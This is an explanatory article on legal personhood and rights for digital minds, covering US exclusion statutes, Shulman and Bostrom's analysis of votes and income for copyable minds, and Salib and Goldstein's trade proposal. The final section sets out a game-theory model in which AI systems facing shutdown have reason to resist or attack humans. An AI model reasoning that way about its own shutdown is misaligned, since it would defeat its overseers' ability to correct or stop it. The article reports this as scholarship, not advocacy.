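# Legal and political status and rights for digital minds

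## What legal personhood is, and the US state laws that deny it to AI

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer and may have experiences or interests of its own. It could be an AI system or an emulation of a particular human brain. Whether any digital minds exist yet is an open question, but philosophers, lawyers and, since 2022, US state legislators have begun to debate what legal status they should have. The debate covers whether a digital mind could own property, sue, vote or receive income support, who would be responsible for harm it caused, and whether its owner could lawfully delete it. Positions so far range from denying digital minds legal personhood, as four US states have done by statute, to giving them fundamental rights like those of humans.

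### Persons in law

An entity has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, whatever the law provides. For legal personhood, the animal-law scholar Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, takes the standard definition from the American jurist John Chipman Gray, who wrote in 1909 that a person in the technical sense is "a subject of legal rights and duties" and added that either rights or duties alone would be enough. On this definition, legal personhood doesn't depend on what the entity itself is like. American law counts companies, municipalities and ships as persons, although nobody thinks a ship can suffer. American courts have consistently refused to make any animal a person, even though animals such as dogs can suffer. Moral and legal status have diverged for humans too. Courts in the slave states treated enslaved people as property but still punished them for crimes,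 as Chief Justice Roger Taney explained in an 1859 case about an enslaved woman accused of stealing mail.

Lawyers divide legal persons into natural persons, today always humans, and corporate persons such as companies. Law creates a company and can dissolve it. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), a proposal for AI rights, says that a human's personhood does not depend on the state in this way, and that a birth certificate only records the state's recognition that a baby is already a person. On this view, if a digital mind ever met the criteria for natural personhood, whatever those prove to be, it would be a person even if a state failed to recognise it, so a statute that denies personhood to AI may be mistaken. Liebman describes an older and more widespread view, on which law creates all legal persons and need not follow any natural facts in doing so. On that view, the statute settles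 the matter within its state.

Gray's definition also conflicts with how courts treat babies and cats. If rights protect choices, as some theorists hold, an infant has none, yet courts treat infants as persons. Other theorists hold that rights protect interests, which would give a cat a right under any cruelty statute, yet no American court treats the cat as a person. Visa Kurki, a legal theorist whose 2019 book Liebman takes as the leading alternative to Gray, answers that personhood is a cluster of "incidents". Active incidents include making contracts, bringing lawsuits and standing trial. Passive ones include protection of life and bodily integrity, owning property, not being property, and counting as the victim of a crime. No single incident is necessary or sufficient for personhood. A company, for example, can own property and sue but cannot vote. Animals have had some statutory protection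 from cruelty in the United States since 1821, and can even benefit from property in trust, without being persons.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer to solve practical problems, and proposes giving AI systems some of these without the rest. A legislature could make an AI system legally responsible for damage without giving it a vote, or forbid cruelty to it without letting it own property.

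All these incidents developed around humans, who each have one mind in one body, so nobody has had to specify which human a right belongs to. A developer can run thousands of instances of one AI model at once, each with its own inputs and memory, and can pause, branch or erase any of them. Before granting rights, lawmakers would have to settle individuation, or what counts as one digital mind, whether it is the stored weights, each instance or something else. Whoever controls the copying could gain a great deal from that choice. Liebman imagines a programmer who creates billions of sentient beings with a few keystrokes. Keeping them in servitude would be an atrocity, but giving votes and claims on resources to billions of minds under corporate or government control could swing elections and drain public goods. Some incidents are easier to extend to copies than others. A ban on cruelty can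 cover every copy without weakening anyone else's protection, whereas each added vote dilutes the rest.

Legal scholars discussed AI personhood long before there were many systems it could apply to. Lawrence Solum's 1992 article *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee and whether it could claim constitutional rights. *Tool or Colleague*, an essay against AI personhood, discusses at length Solum's worry that denying AI personhood might resemble the reasoning of slave owners, a comparison he considered but rejected. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested a "specific legal status for robots" as "electronic persons", which the Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026) cites as a sign of where the debate could go. The Parliament was mostly concerned with who pays for damage, and no EU law followed.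 In 2024 Cody Fenwick's profile of the problem for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, called for legal and policy research on digital minds. No court has recognised an AI as a person. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that a robot named Sophia had become a citizen, but the government never released a document confirming this, and Liebman thinks it was probably a publicity stunt.

### Four statutes, two kinds of wording

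Legislators have acted faster than courts, and have moved to deny AI legal personhood. An exclusion law is a statute that denies AI legal personhood, declares AI not conscious, or does both. Idaho passed the first. In early 2022, Representative Tammy Nichols warned a House committee of orangutans with rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. The bill aimed to head off attempts to protect animals and natural features by giving them a person's rights, the Associated Press reported in East Idaho News' *Bill would bar Idaho's lands and animals from 'personhood'*. The bill also covered AI. The governor signed it on 31 March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to the bill history on the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022) page.

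Under Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), AI, nonhuman animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho". A second sentence preserves the status of companies, municipalities and other bodies that Idaho already recognised. The section is in the chapter on parties to lawsuits and does not define personhood or artificial intelligence. If natural personhood is something a state recognises rather than grants, an ingenious lawyer could argue that a ban on granting personhood does not cover it.

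Utah closed that gap two years later. Under Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024), a governmental entity, which includes the courts and the Legislature, "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" eleven kinds of thing, among them AI, weather, plants and astronomical objects. The statute defines legal personhood to include the rights and obligations of both individuals and persons other than individuals, so the ban covers natural and corporate personhood.

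North Dakota and Tennessee took the milder step of amending a definition. North Dakota's bill began as the most sweeping of the four. An early draft from the North Dakota Legislative Assembly ranked an individual's rights above those of AI, animals and corporations, and it denied personhood to corporations as well, though a second section exempted existing ones. Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* (2023) traced the measure to fears that digital systems would replace human government. The version that passed, the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* (2023), changes the general definitions in the state code so that "person" excludes environmental elements, AI, animals and inanimate objects. Those definitions apply "unless the context otherwise requires", according to the text reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack. A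 later statute could therefore define "person" differently for its own purposes without repealing anything, and Liebman accordingly treats North Dakota's law as an aid to interpretation, not a prohibition.

Tennessee's original bill would also have defined "life" and "natural person". LegiList's *SB 837* records that the Senate cut those definitions in April 2026 and kept one sentence, which says that a "person" does not include AI, a computer algorithm, a software program, computer hardware "or any type of machine". FastDemocracy's bill tracker page, *HB 849*, lists the resulting law as Public Chapter 781.

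*It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, describes all four laws as bans on AI legal personhood. That is a fair description of their current effect, but the two definitions would be much easier to overcome than the two prohibitions. None of the four texts mentions consciousness. Utah defines a human being as a member of the species Homo sapiens and does not define AI, so the status there of the other kind of digital mind, an emulated human brain, is unclear. Tennessee's term "software program" would seem to include one.

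### The newer bills

Since 2025, sponsors have introduced bills that name AI explicitly and go further than earlier ones. Ohio's House Bill 469 would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state" and bar anyone from treating them as persons or as having consciousness or self-awareness. *Ohio House Bill 469*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, quotes these clauses and the bill's definition of AI, which covers any program or machine that can imitate human thinking, for instance by learning or solving problems. This would include a brain emulation and, read literally, much ordinary software.

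The official summary of Missouri House bill *HB 1746*, the "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act", has much the same language and adds that no AI may be a spouse or domestic partner. *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers* (Didonna, 2026) describes a companion measure in the Missouri Senate that would also keep AI from serving as a company officer, director or manager, holding title to property, or bearing fault or liability. Wisconsin's AB 959 proposed denying AI marriage and every other legal right and responsibility, and declaring that AI is not conscious, sentient or self-aware.

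The newest proposal is in Kentucky. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reported in September that Representative Adrielle Camuel was introducing a measure to confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it as a shield from criminal liability. Camuel is a Democrat, and North Dakota's Senate passed its law without a dissenting vote. Both facts complicate Liebman's account, based on Idaho and Utah, of excluding AI from personhood as a conservative and religious project.

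| State | Measure | Treatment of AI | Non-consciousness clause | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | HB 720 | No grant of personhood | No | In force since July 2022 (House 50–17, Senate 30–5) |
| North Dakota | HB 1361 | Outside the definition of "person" | No | Enacted 2023 (House 85–5, Senate 47–0) |
| Utah | HB 249 | No grant or recognition by courts, Legislature or rule-making bodies | No | In force since May 2024 (House 58–11, Senate 19–6) |
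| Tennessee | HB 849 / SB 837 | Outside the definition of "person" | No | Enacted April 2026 (House 93–2, Senate 26–6) |
| Ohio | HB 469 | No personhood of any form | Yes | Bill |
| Missouri | HB 1746, SB 859 | No personhood, no marriage; SB 859 adds property and company office | Yes | Bills |
| Wisconsin | AB 959 | No rights or responsibilities, including marriage | Yes | Bill, not enacted |
| Kentucky | Camuel proposal | Not a person; no shield from criminal liability | None reported | Announced September 2026 |

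At the start of September 2026, AI Frontiers still counted only the first four as law. Ohio's two-year legislative session ends at the end of December, and any bill that hasn't passed by then must be reintroduced.

*Denying Personhood to AI*, a May 2026 study by Austin Smith, Lucius Caviola and Heather Alexander, examines all the bills from Idaho's onward. Their post *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* reports that they found bills in twelve states, four of them enacted, with near-verbatim text in many and ample evidence of coordination between states. For example, the summary of Missouri's *HB 721*, a 2025 House bill, repeats Utah's list, including the atmospheric gases. Tony Rost, who directs The Harder Problem, reports in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, published in The Regulatory Review, that legislators in Washington and South Carolina also copied the list.

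The study identifies religion, liability and child safety as motives for the bills, and a reaction against the "rights of nature" movement as a further motive for those of 2022 to 2024. It reports virtually no organised opposition, but a national environmental group urged Utah's governor to veto HB 249 and the Senate split on party lines, according to KSL's *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback*. Opponents in Utah seem to have defended rivers and animals, but not AI. Smith, Caviola and Alexander think the bills are premature, so they are not neutral observers.

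### What an exclusion law can and cannot do

An exclusion law binds the public bodies of the state that passed it, but for now it changes very little, because AI systems have no rights in any state, with or without such a law. According to AI Frontiers, the laws mainly affect courts, because judges can arguably make law under the common law and these statutes stop them from doing so for AI. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which litigates on behalf of animals, has challenged Utah's law, arguing that restricting courts in this way breaches the separation of powers. Even without these statutes, American judges were unlikely to recognise an AI system as a legal person soon. They have repeatedly refused to recognise chimpanzees and elephants, often on the ground that such questions belong to legislatures.

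Utah's law lists the Legislature among the bodies that may not grant personhood, but it is an ordinary statute. A legislature cannot bind its successors, so a later majority could repeal it. The law also does not bind Congress, other states, or a federal court deciding what "person" means in the US Constitution.

A statute cannot settle whether a system is conscious. Legislators do define death and intoxication for legal purposes, but as Rost points out in The Regulatory Review, those definitions rest on broad scientific agreement. There is no such agreement about AI consciousness. He cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 per cent that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade. A clause like Ohio's would create a legal fiction, because courts would have to treat every AI system as nonsentient even if later evidence showed otherwise.

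That fiction creates an obstacle to welfare laws that a bare denial of personhood does not. Idaho denies personhood to animals but also punishes cruelty to them. These laws are consistent because protection from cruelty is one of many elements of legal personhood and can be granted without the others. A state with Idaho's wording could presumably pass a welfare law for AI systems too. A state with Ohio's wording would first have to repeal its finding that there was nobody to protect, or make an exception to it.

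### The case for exclusion and the case for waiting

The sponsors' most practical reason is accountability. Cody Maynard, who sponsored a bill that Oklahoma's House passed 94 to 2 in March 2026, told Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* that he wanted to make sure companies "can't shift off any accidents onto the AI". Michael Froomkin, a law professor interviewed for the same article, also worries that AI companies will use their products as liability shields. But he thinks a more pressing problem is that some states haven't settled whether a chatbot is a product or a service, and the liability rules for the two differ greatly. Denying AI personhood doesn't settle that question, and it removes a shield that no company yet has. The Kentucky sponsor's stated aim addresses accountability more directly. *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield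 criminals from responsibility* (Buczek, 2026) reports that she wants nobody to escape criminal responsibility by having used AI, a rule that a legislature could enact without mentioning personhood.

Some sponsors oppose AI personhood on religious grounds. When asked how he could be sure that AI would never develop inner experience, Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored Ohio's bill, answered "imago dei", the doctrine that humans bear the image of God. This is relevant to natural personhood, because if human rights rest on God's image, no machine qualifies, however it behaves. But people who don't share the belief have no reason to accept the conclusion. Some sponsors also use the doctrine to deny AI corporate personhood, but the same reasoning would deny it to limited companies, which don't bear God's image either.

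*Legal Personhood of Potential People* raises a different objection: states with exclusion laws have also declared embryos to be people, so their legislators credit an embryo's potential while ignoring AI's. I think Claggett can easily reply that the embryo is human. The objection applies only to legislators who base the embryo's personhood on what it may become.

Child safety is the weakest of the three. In Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the bill's sponsors cite deaths linked to AI companions alongside AI candidates and AI chief executives. It is hard to see how denying AI legal personhood would prevent such deaths, since a lonely teenager's attachment to a chatbot does not depend on whether state law defines it as a person. Smith, Caviola and Alexander suggest restricting children's access to chatbots instead. AI Frontiers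 likewise recommends addressing AI marriage through a law limited to marriage.

A recent secular argument for exclusion owes little to these sponsors. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that human-like rights require a consciousness able to ground personhood, and that the architecture of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely. It adds that even a conscious frontier system would have the wrong kind of consciousness, a problem made worse by the swarm-like way such systems run. The paper also opposes corporate personhood for AI, partly from fear of losing control. For some opponents of AI rights, that fear includes losing the power to shut a system down. The paper does not rule out artificial consciousness. Its scientific argument concerns the systems of 2026, so it supports refusing those systems personhood now better than it supports a declaration about all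 future AI.

Rost objects that none of the laws or bills has a sunset clause or a procedure for scientific review, and that none distinguishes today's systems from later ones. His claim that each such law closes the question permanently is overstated, since legislatures can always repeal it. The stronger objection is inertia, which he illustrates with the Dickey Amendment of 1996. Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control from using funds to promote gun control, and although research on gun violence remained legal, its funding fell by 96 per cent. The parallel is loose, as Rost partly admits, because the exclusion bills do not restrict research funding. Still, if Oklahoma's bill had the sunset clause he proposes, set at ten years, it would deny personhood today exactly as Maynard wants, and a later legislature would have to reconsider the question.

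Maynard answers the charge of haste by saying that the state needs to "get out in front". This argument has some merit, because once companies make money from AI persons, they will lobby to keep them, and the state will find it harder to refuse personhood. But the argument supports only the clause denying personhood. Declaring that AI is not conscious adds nothing to accountability beyond what that clause already provides, and it commits the state to a position on a question where its legislators have no special knowledge.

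A legislature that refuses personhood to every AI never has to count AIs, an advantage missing from the sponsors' stated reasons. AI Frontiers concedes that if digital persons could vote, a single company could create very large numbers of them and take political power for itself. It proposes banning AI voting but leaving other kinds of status open, which means deciding, for each right, whether it is safe to give to an entity that can multiply.

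## Shulman and Bostrom on votes, income and property for minds that can be copied

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, then both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made an early attempt to work out which rights would be safe. The paper predates all four exclusion laws and became a book chapter in 2021. They supposed that some digital minds are conscious and matter morally at least as much as humans do, and asked what would follow if a democratic welfare state treated such minds as equals. They concluded that it could not give everyone all three of an equal vote, an equal income and the freedom to reproduce without great loss to humans.

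### Why the three conflict

The argument starts with the fact that anyone with spare hardware can copy software quickly. As long as a digital mind earns more than its hardware costs, people have a reason to run more of them, so the population could multiply many times over within a human lifetime. As more minds compete for work, wages would fall towards the cost of running a digital mind, which may be too little for a human to live on. Humans would then need income support just as the number of digital minds claiming it was growing rapidly.

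Digital minds would probably need few resources. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy one human needs for a month might sustain ten digital minds for a year. Computer clocks also tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, so with enough hardware a digital mind might live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. The paper uses the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more well-being out of resources than any human could. It is a less pejorative term for what the philosopher Robert Nozick called a utility monster. Simple utilitarianism implies giving such beings everything and letting humanity die out once it is no longer useful. Most people reject that, but Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary democratic principles are enough to put humans in serious difficulty.

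David Mathers summarised the paper for Arb Research in 2022 and published eleven criticisms of it in a companion post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*. He points out that the paper counts easy copying as a way of becoming a super-beneficiary, although copying a mind doesn't make any one copy better at turning resources into well-being. He is right, but large numbers alone would cause the political problem. A hundred million digital minds with ordinary capacities for happiness would outvote a million humans.

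Suppose that 1,000 voters are about to split 501 to 499, and that one voter on the losing side is a digital mind. Before the poll, it makes three copies of itself, each with the same views and its own vote. Its side now wins 502 to 501.

In the other case, a government divides $1 billion a month equally among a million humans, who get $1,000 each. If 99 million digital minds join the scheme, everyone gets $10. On Shulman and Bostrom's energy ratio, a digital mind costs 1/120 as much to support as a human. If a human needs the full $1,000 a month, a digital mind needs about $8.33, so it can live on $10. The same payment would support a human for about seven hours.

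In a companion post, Mathers denies that fairness requires equal payments. Many welfare states pay disabled people more because they need more, and few people think this discriminates against everyone else. The government could pay humans $1,000 and digital minds $8.33, at a total cost of $1.825 billion a month, less than double the original budget. This answers the example well, but it fails if many more copies are made. With 10 billion digital minds, the monthly bill would pass $84 billion, and no formula for dividing the fund can protect it if the number of claimants can grow freely.

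Unrestricted reproduction therefore causes both problems. A state that limited it could keep equal votes and decent incomes, but one that changed only its voting rules would still run out of money.

The law professor Ryan Calo had already described half of this conflict in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), calling it the "Copy or Vote Paradox". He imagines a machine that claims to be self-aware, which nobody can disprove. The machine has read *Skinner v. Oklahoma*, the 1942 case in which the US Supreme Court called procreation "one of the basic civil rights of man", and it claims a right to copy itself. Its copies then ask to count towards representation in Congress, and eventually to vote. Calo asks which right we should take away, but doesn't answer. He doubted that machines would ever think like people, and used the example to show how much scholars missed by studying questions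 about conscious machines one at a time.

The request about Congress matters because states receive seats in the House of Representatives according to their population, which includes residents who cannot vote. If the census counted copies as persons, they could shift seats between states even under AI Frontiers' proposal to ban AI voting.

Calo asked in The Boston Globe's *robots need civil rights too* (2017) whether a robot with an adult mind from its first day would have to wait 35 years to run for president. A minimum voting age of 18 would make new copies wait 18 years to vote if the law measured age in calendar years from the date of copying. If it counted years of experience, a mind running a thousand times faster than a human's would reach voting age in under a week.

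### How fast numbers might grow

For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including digital minds researchers, AI policy experts, philosophers and professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as one capable of subjective experience, with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare (the capacity to benefit or be harmed). They asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median respondent expected digital minds to match the combined welfare capacity of 1,000 humans within one year of the first one's creation, a million within two years, a billion within five and a trillion within ten.

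These figures measure welfare capacity rather than the number of minds, so a single vast mind might count as many humans. But most respondents doubted that minds with more than a thousand times a human's capacity would contribute much in the first decade, so they were probably thinking mainly of large numbers of minds.

Respondents disagreed widely. Even without those who answered "never", the mean estimate for reaching the equivalent of a billion humans was 89 years. The starting assumption is also uncertain, because the median respondent gave only a 40 per cent chance of any digital mind by 2040. Most respondents had some connection to effective altruism, LessWrong or AI safety, and Caviola and Saad acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important. The survey is poor evidence for any particular date, but better evidence that legislators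 might have very little time once the first digital mind exists, since the equivalent of a million new citizens could arrive within half a presidential term if the medians are roughly right.

### Shared votes, quotas and bonds

One of Shulman and Bostrom's remedies is to make anyone who duplicates themselves share their voting power with the duplicates. In the election above, the four minds would have a quarter of a vote each and the result would stay at 501 to 499. The state could also set a quota and issue permits to reproduce. Or it could require creators to post a bond large enough to meet a new mind's needs before making it. At $8.33 a month, ten years of support would cost $1,000 per mind, so creating 99 million digital minds would require a bond of $99 billion.

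A bond protects the welfare budget but not the election, since the three copies that changed the result would have cost only $3,000. Sharing votes protects only the election. A quota can protect both, but it directly restricts reproduction.

Vote-sharing also assumes that the creator has a vote. Companies have none, and Caviola and Saad's respondents widely expected companies to lead in producing digital minds during the first decade. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) accept that other changes might also be necessary in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative claims. They write that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds.

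Merging complicates matters further. In a blog post, *how robots and monsters might break* (2015), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes a being that splits into a million individuals, claims rights for each of them, including a vote, and later merges back into one. In *Strange Intelligence* (2026), he argues that these "fission-fusion monsters" are as awkward for theories of individual rights as utility monsters are for theories that add up welfare, because individual rights require stable, countable individuals.

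Sharing votes solves Schwitzgebel's voting case, since a million copies would have only one vote between them. It works less well if the copies never merge. Suppose the four minds in the election spend twenty years in different jobs and come to disagree about almost everything. By any ordinary standard they are now four people, yet each still has a quarter of a vote. If one of them died, the others might claim a third each, which would give every copy an interest in the others' deaths. The law could let copies earn full votes as they grew apart, but then a creator willing to wait could still win elections by copying.

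*Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) suggests a reason to make copies wait before they can vote. Following the political philosopher John Rawls, it defines a person by two capacities, for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good. It argues that an AI system could have both without being sentient. People exercise these capacities over a whole life. An instance that runs for only a few minutes might be sentient, but it is much less clear that it could be a person. On this view, a state could refuse votes to copies made the night before an election without denying that they can suffer. Refusing votes to copies that had lasted for years would be harder to justify.

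### Would we accept the same rules for ourselves?

All these remedies restrict digital minds in ways that the law doesn't restrict humans. Parents, for example, don't have to share a vote with their children. To judge whether this is unfair, Shulman and Bostrom ask whether we would accept the same rules for humans with the same abilities. If people could pour garden waste into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes, societies would probably limit births, because otherwise a few people could bankrupt the welfare system. If people could duplicate themselves, societies would probably change their constitutions to stop whoever could afford the most clones from winning elections. Insofar as we would accept such rules for humans, similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds.

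A society's probable response is not always the right one. Oklahoma law allowed repeat offenders to be sterilised until the Supreme Court struck it down in *Skinner*. The test is more useful for detecting rules that single out digital minds merely for being digital. A blanket ban on AI voting seems to fail it, because if some humans could clone themselves, we would not take the vote away from every human, including those who had never done so.

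*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* pairs the test with two principles. The principle of substrate non-discrimination holds that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whether they run on neurons or on chips. The principle of ontogeny non-discrimination holds that they also have the same moral status if they differ only in how they came into existence. Mathers notes in a companion post that the substrate principle is weaker than its name suggests. Someone who believes that only biological neurons can produce consciousness can accept it and still deny digital minds any moral status. Ohio's proposed declaration that AI is nonsentient would also be consistent with the principle, if the declaration were true.

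The ontogeny principle seems to count against vote-sharing. A copy did not choose how it came into existence, and most legal systems no longer penalise children for being born outside marriage. Bostrom and Shulman reply that equal moral status doesn't require equal treatment. For example, a doctor may give a life-saving treatment to the younger of two patients because she has more to gain, without thinking that the older one matters less. They argue that the law might limit the political power of copies made through illegal mass replication, so that people have less reason to make them.

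Deterrence is a weak justification for taking voting power from copies, because it was also used to justify penalising children born outside marriage. There is a better justification when a mind chooses to copy itself. All four minds in the election example remember deciding to make copies, and each has as good a claim as the others to be the one who decided, so none of them is penalised for a stranger's choice. This justification fails when a company makes the copies without asking. It would then be fairer to restrict the company than to take voting power from the minds it made.

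Having no vote at all would be a serious loss to a digital mind. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes Emma, an imagined AI with a mind much like an adult human's, who lives under laws and economic rules but cannot vote, own property or freely make contracts. Emma may not even develop political views, because the developer wants a product that annoys nobody. In the interview *Jeff Sebo on digital minds*, the philosopher distinguishes the rights people have as persons from the political rights of citizens. A state could use this distinction to protect Emma without granting a vote, as it does with foreign residents. But unlike Emma, foreign residents can usually vote in another country.

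### Dividing the wealth

Voting rules and quotas will not protect humans for long if a digital majority can repeal them. One response is to defend human privilege openly. States already favour their own citizens over poorer foreigners, and perhaps humans can justifiably favour their own community in the same way. Shulman and Bostrom are wary of this argument because people have often used similar ones to justify oppression. They also note that an AI assistant may belong to its user's community more than a human on the other side of the world does.

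Shulman and Bostrom prefer a compromise that both sides would want to keep. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all resources to super-beneficiaries, and a compromise that gives super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. A total utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of well-being, would consider the compromise about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that for humans it may be at least 90 per cent as good as keeping everything, because an economy run by digital minds would be astronomically rich.

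Mathers complains that Shulman and Bostrom never explain the 90 per cent, and assumes they mean that extra money matters less and less to people who are already rich. He adds that Bostrom had earlier acknowledged that future humans might find new and expensive ways of being very happy. If the compromise were adopted before the economy had grown 10,000-fold, receiving 0.01 per cent of resources would also leave humans poorer than they are today. It therefore needs a transitional arrangement, which the paper doesn't provide. *Propositions* considers a much larger human share, for example 10 per cent, but presents this as the least secure of its suggested minimums.

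Shulman and Bostrom suggest keeping the agreement stable by creating a supermajority of digital minds that want to uphold it. This looks like cheating, since one party would be designing the other to agree. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza are especially worried about human-grade AI designed to want to sacrifice itself cheerfully for its creators. They want such AI to be free to explore values other than those we might impose.

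Shulman and Bostrom reply that parents can leave their children's desires to nature, but a programmer has no such default and must choose some preferences. They also think a designer could avoid the guilt and inner conflict that an engineered child might suffer, for instance by giving the mind only a mild preference for respecting humans' interests. Designers do have to choose, but it doesn't follow that they may choose whatever benefits them. Under this compromise, though, digital minds give up only one ten-thousandth of the resources. Schwitzgebel and Garza's worry applies much more strongly to designing minds to work for nothing.

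### Work, stored minds and the ownership of code

*Propositions* holds that nobody should make an AI work without its informed consent if it can give it. But consent can fail to protect workers even if nobody has engineered them to give it. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 digital minds refuse to work for pay that only covers their running costs, and one agrees. Employers will copy that one, and soon almost every worker will be a copy of it. Bostrom and Shulman warn that this could create an "enormous exploited underclass." A minimum wage or a limit on copying would protect such workers better than asking for their consent.

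They also suggest that copies might share rights and responsibilities. The law holds a woman of fifty responsible for what she did at thirty, and two recent copies may be more alike than one person at those two ages. This is a good reason to hold every copy responsible for what the original did before the copying. It gives little support for holding one copy responsible for what another did afterwards, because the law does not hold people responsible for what their twins do.

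For the most advanced current AI systems, Bostrom and Shulman recommend storing the final state of every instance, or at least enough information to reconstruct it, so that people could later revive the system and improve its existence. They think spending about 0.1 per cent of the budget on this may be reasonable. Storage would also let a developer restrict a system now for safety and compensate it later. But some minds might not want to come back. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a right to leave certain conditions permanently, which would forbid reloading a saved copy that had objected to it.

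Copying causes fewer problems for ordinary property than for votes or stipends. If a mind with $1,000 makes three copies of itself, the four of them still have only $1,000 between them. A mind's own code is different, because anyone who buys it can run it and get the same skills. Suppose a developer spends $100 million training a model and one instance sells the weights for $1 million. The developer may never recover its money, and the other copies may no longer be able to make a living from those skills. Bostrom and Shulman therefore think the law might have to stop individual instances from selling valuable intellectual property that they embody, so that developers still have a reason to invest in training.

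The rule would leave a digital mind with less control over its abilities than a human employee has, since an employee can take her skills to a competitor. But an employee who changes jobs doesn't give her new employer a copy of herself. If the code is enough to run a conscious mind, the buyer acquires a mind along with its skills. For the same reason, Bostrom and Shulman say that software piracy could amount to kidnapping and human trafficking. The authorities would need to see inside privately owned computers to detect it, so Bostrom and Shulman propose a digital inspector that could search a machine completely, report any crime it found, and then discard its memories of the search.

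## Property, contracts and liability through companies run by AIs

Shulman and Bostrom's compromise is meant for digital minds that are conscious and matter morally. Other scholars would give AI systems some economic rights whether or not the systems have experiences, both to keep humans safe and to ensure that somebody can be held responsible when AI systems cause harm.

### Trade instead of conflict

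In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider AI systems that plan at least as well as humans, have goals their makers did not intend, and might win a fight with humanity but could not be sure of winning. The law treats such a system as its owner's property. If its goals overlap with the owner's by 40 per cent and a replacement's would overlap by 80 per cent, the owner has good reason to switch it off, and the police and courts will back the owner. The AI then has a reason to resist the owner, the police and the courts.

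Salib and Goldstein model the relationship between humans and AIs as a game. Each side can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently.

| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and AIs each do better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking yields 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if it stays peaceful. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had stayed peaceful. Threatening the AIs with punishment doesn't change this, because they already expect humans to shut them down.

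Salib and Goldstein doubt that a right not to be deleted would work as a remedy, because whatever it gives to AIs it takes from humans. In one version of the game, humans keep AIs working for them but treat them better, so that humans get 3,500 and AIs get 1,500. AIs then get more by obeying than the 1,000 they would get by fighting, and humans get more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving AIs alone. But if a successful attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division is better for both sides, because AIs need at least 1,000 to go on obeying, which leaves humans with less than 3,000. AIs would also have reason to doubt that humans would keep honouring a right that took so much from them.

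Contracts are different because both parties gain. Humans might give an AI computing time for its own projects in return for a vaccine. A court can enforce a small sale like this, but nobody could enforce a contract not to attack, since a successful attack would leave no court to sue in. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side and the exchanges can continue indefinitely. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. AIs would also need property rights so that they could keep what they earned. They would need the right to sue people who harmed them, because otherwise humans could threaten them into bad bargains.

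This result depends on how long both sides expect trade to last. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means counting later gains for less, and say that including it would generally just require more rounds. That is true only if the discount is tiny. If each round had a one in a thousand chance of being the last, trade would be worth 3,000 on average, and an immediate attack would still yield more. The numbers are only illustrative, and trade worth 10 a round would easily yield more than attacking. But even without discounting, a side that expects an attack does best to attack too. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, before AIs become dangerous, to show that humans intend to cooperate.

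They also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. In one randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. However, neither group could expect to become vastly more capable than the other within a few years.

Humans must also have something to sell. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but that time is worth $500, so she saves money by paying a slower accountant $300. Similarly, an AI that was better than humans at everything might still hire them to maintain its servers if it was short of computer chips. If it was short of energy, it would do better to take the energy that keeps humans alive. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and also that economic rights would not restrain an AI powerful enough to defeat humans with almost no losses.

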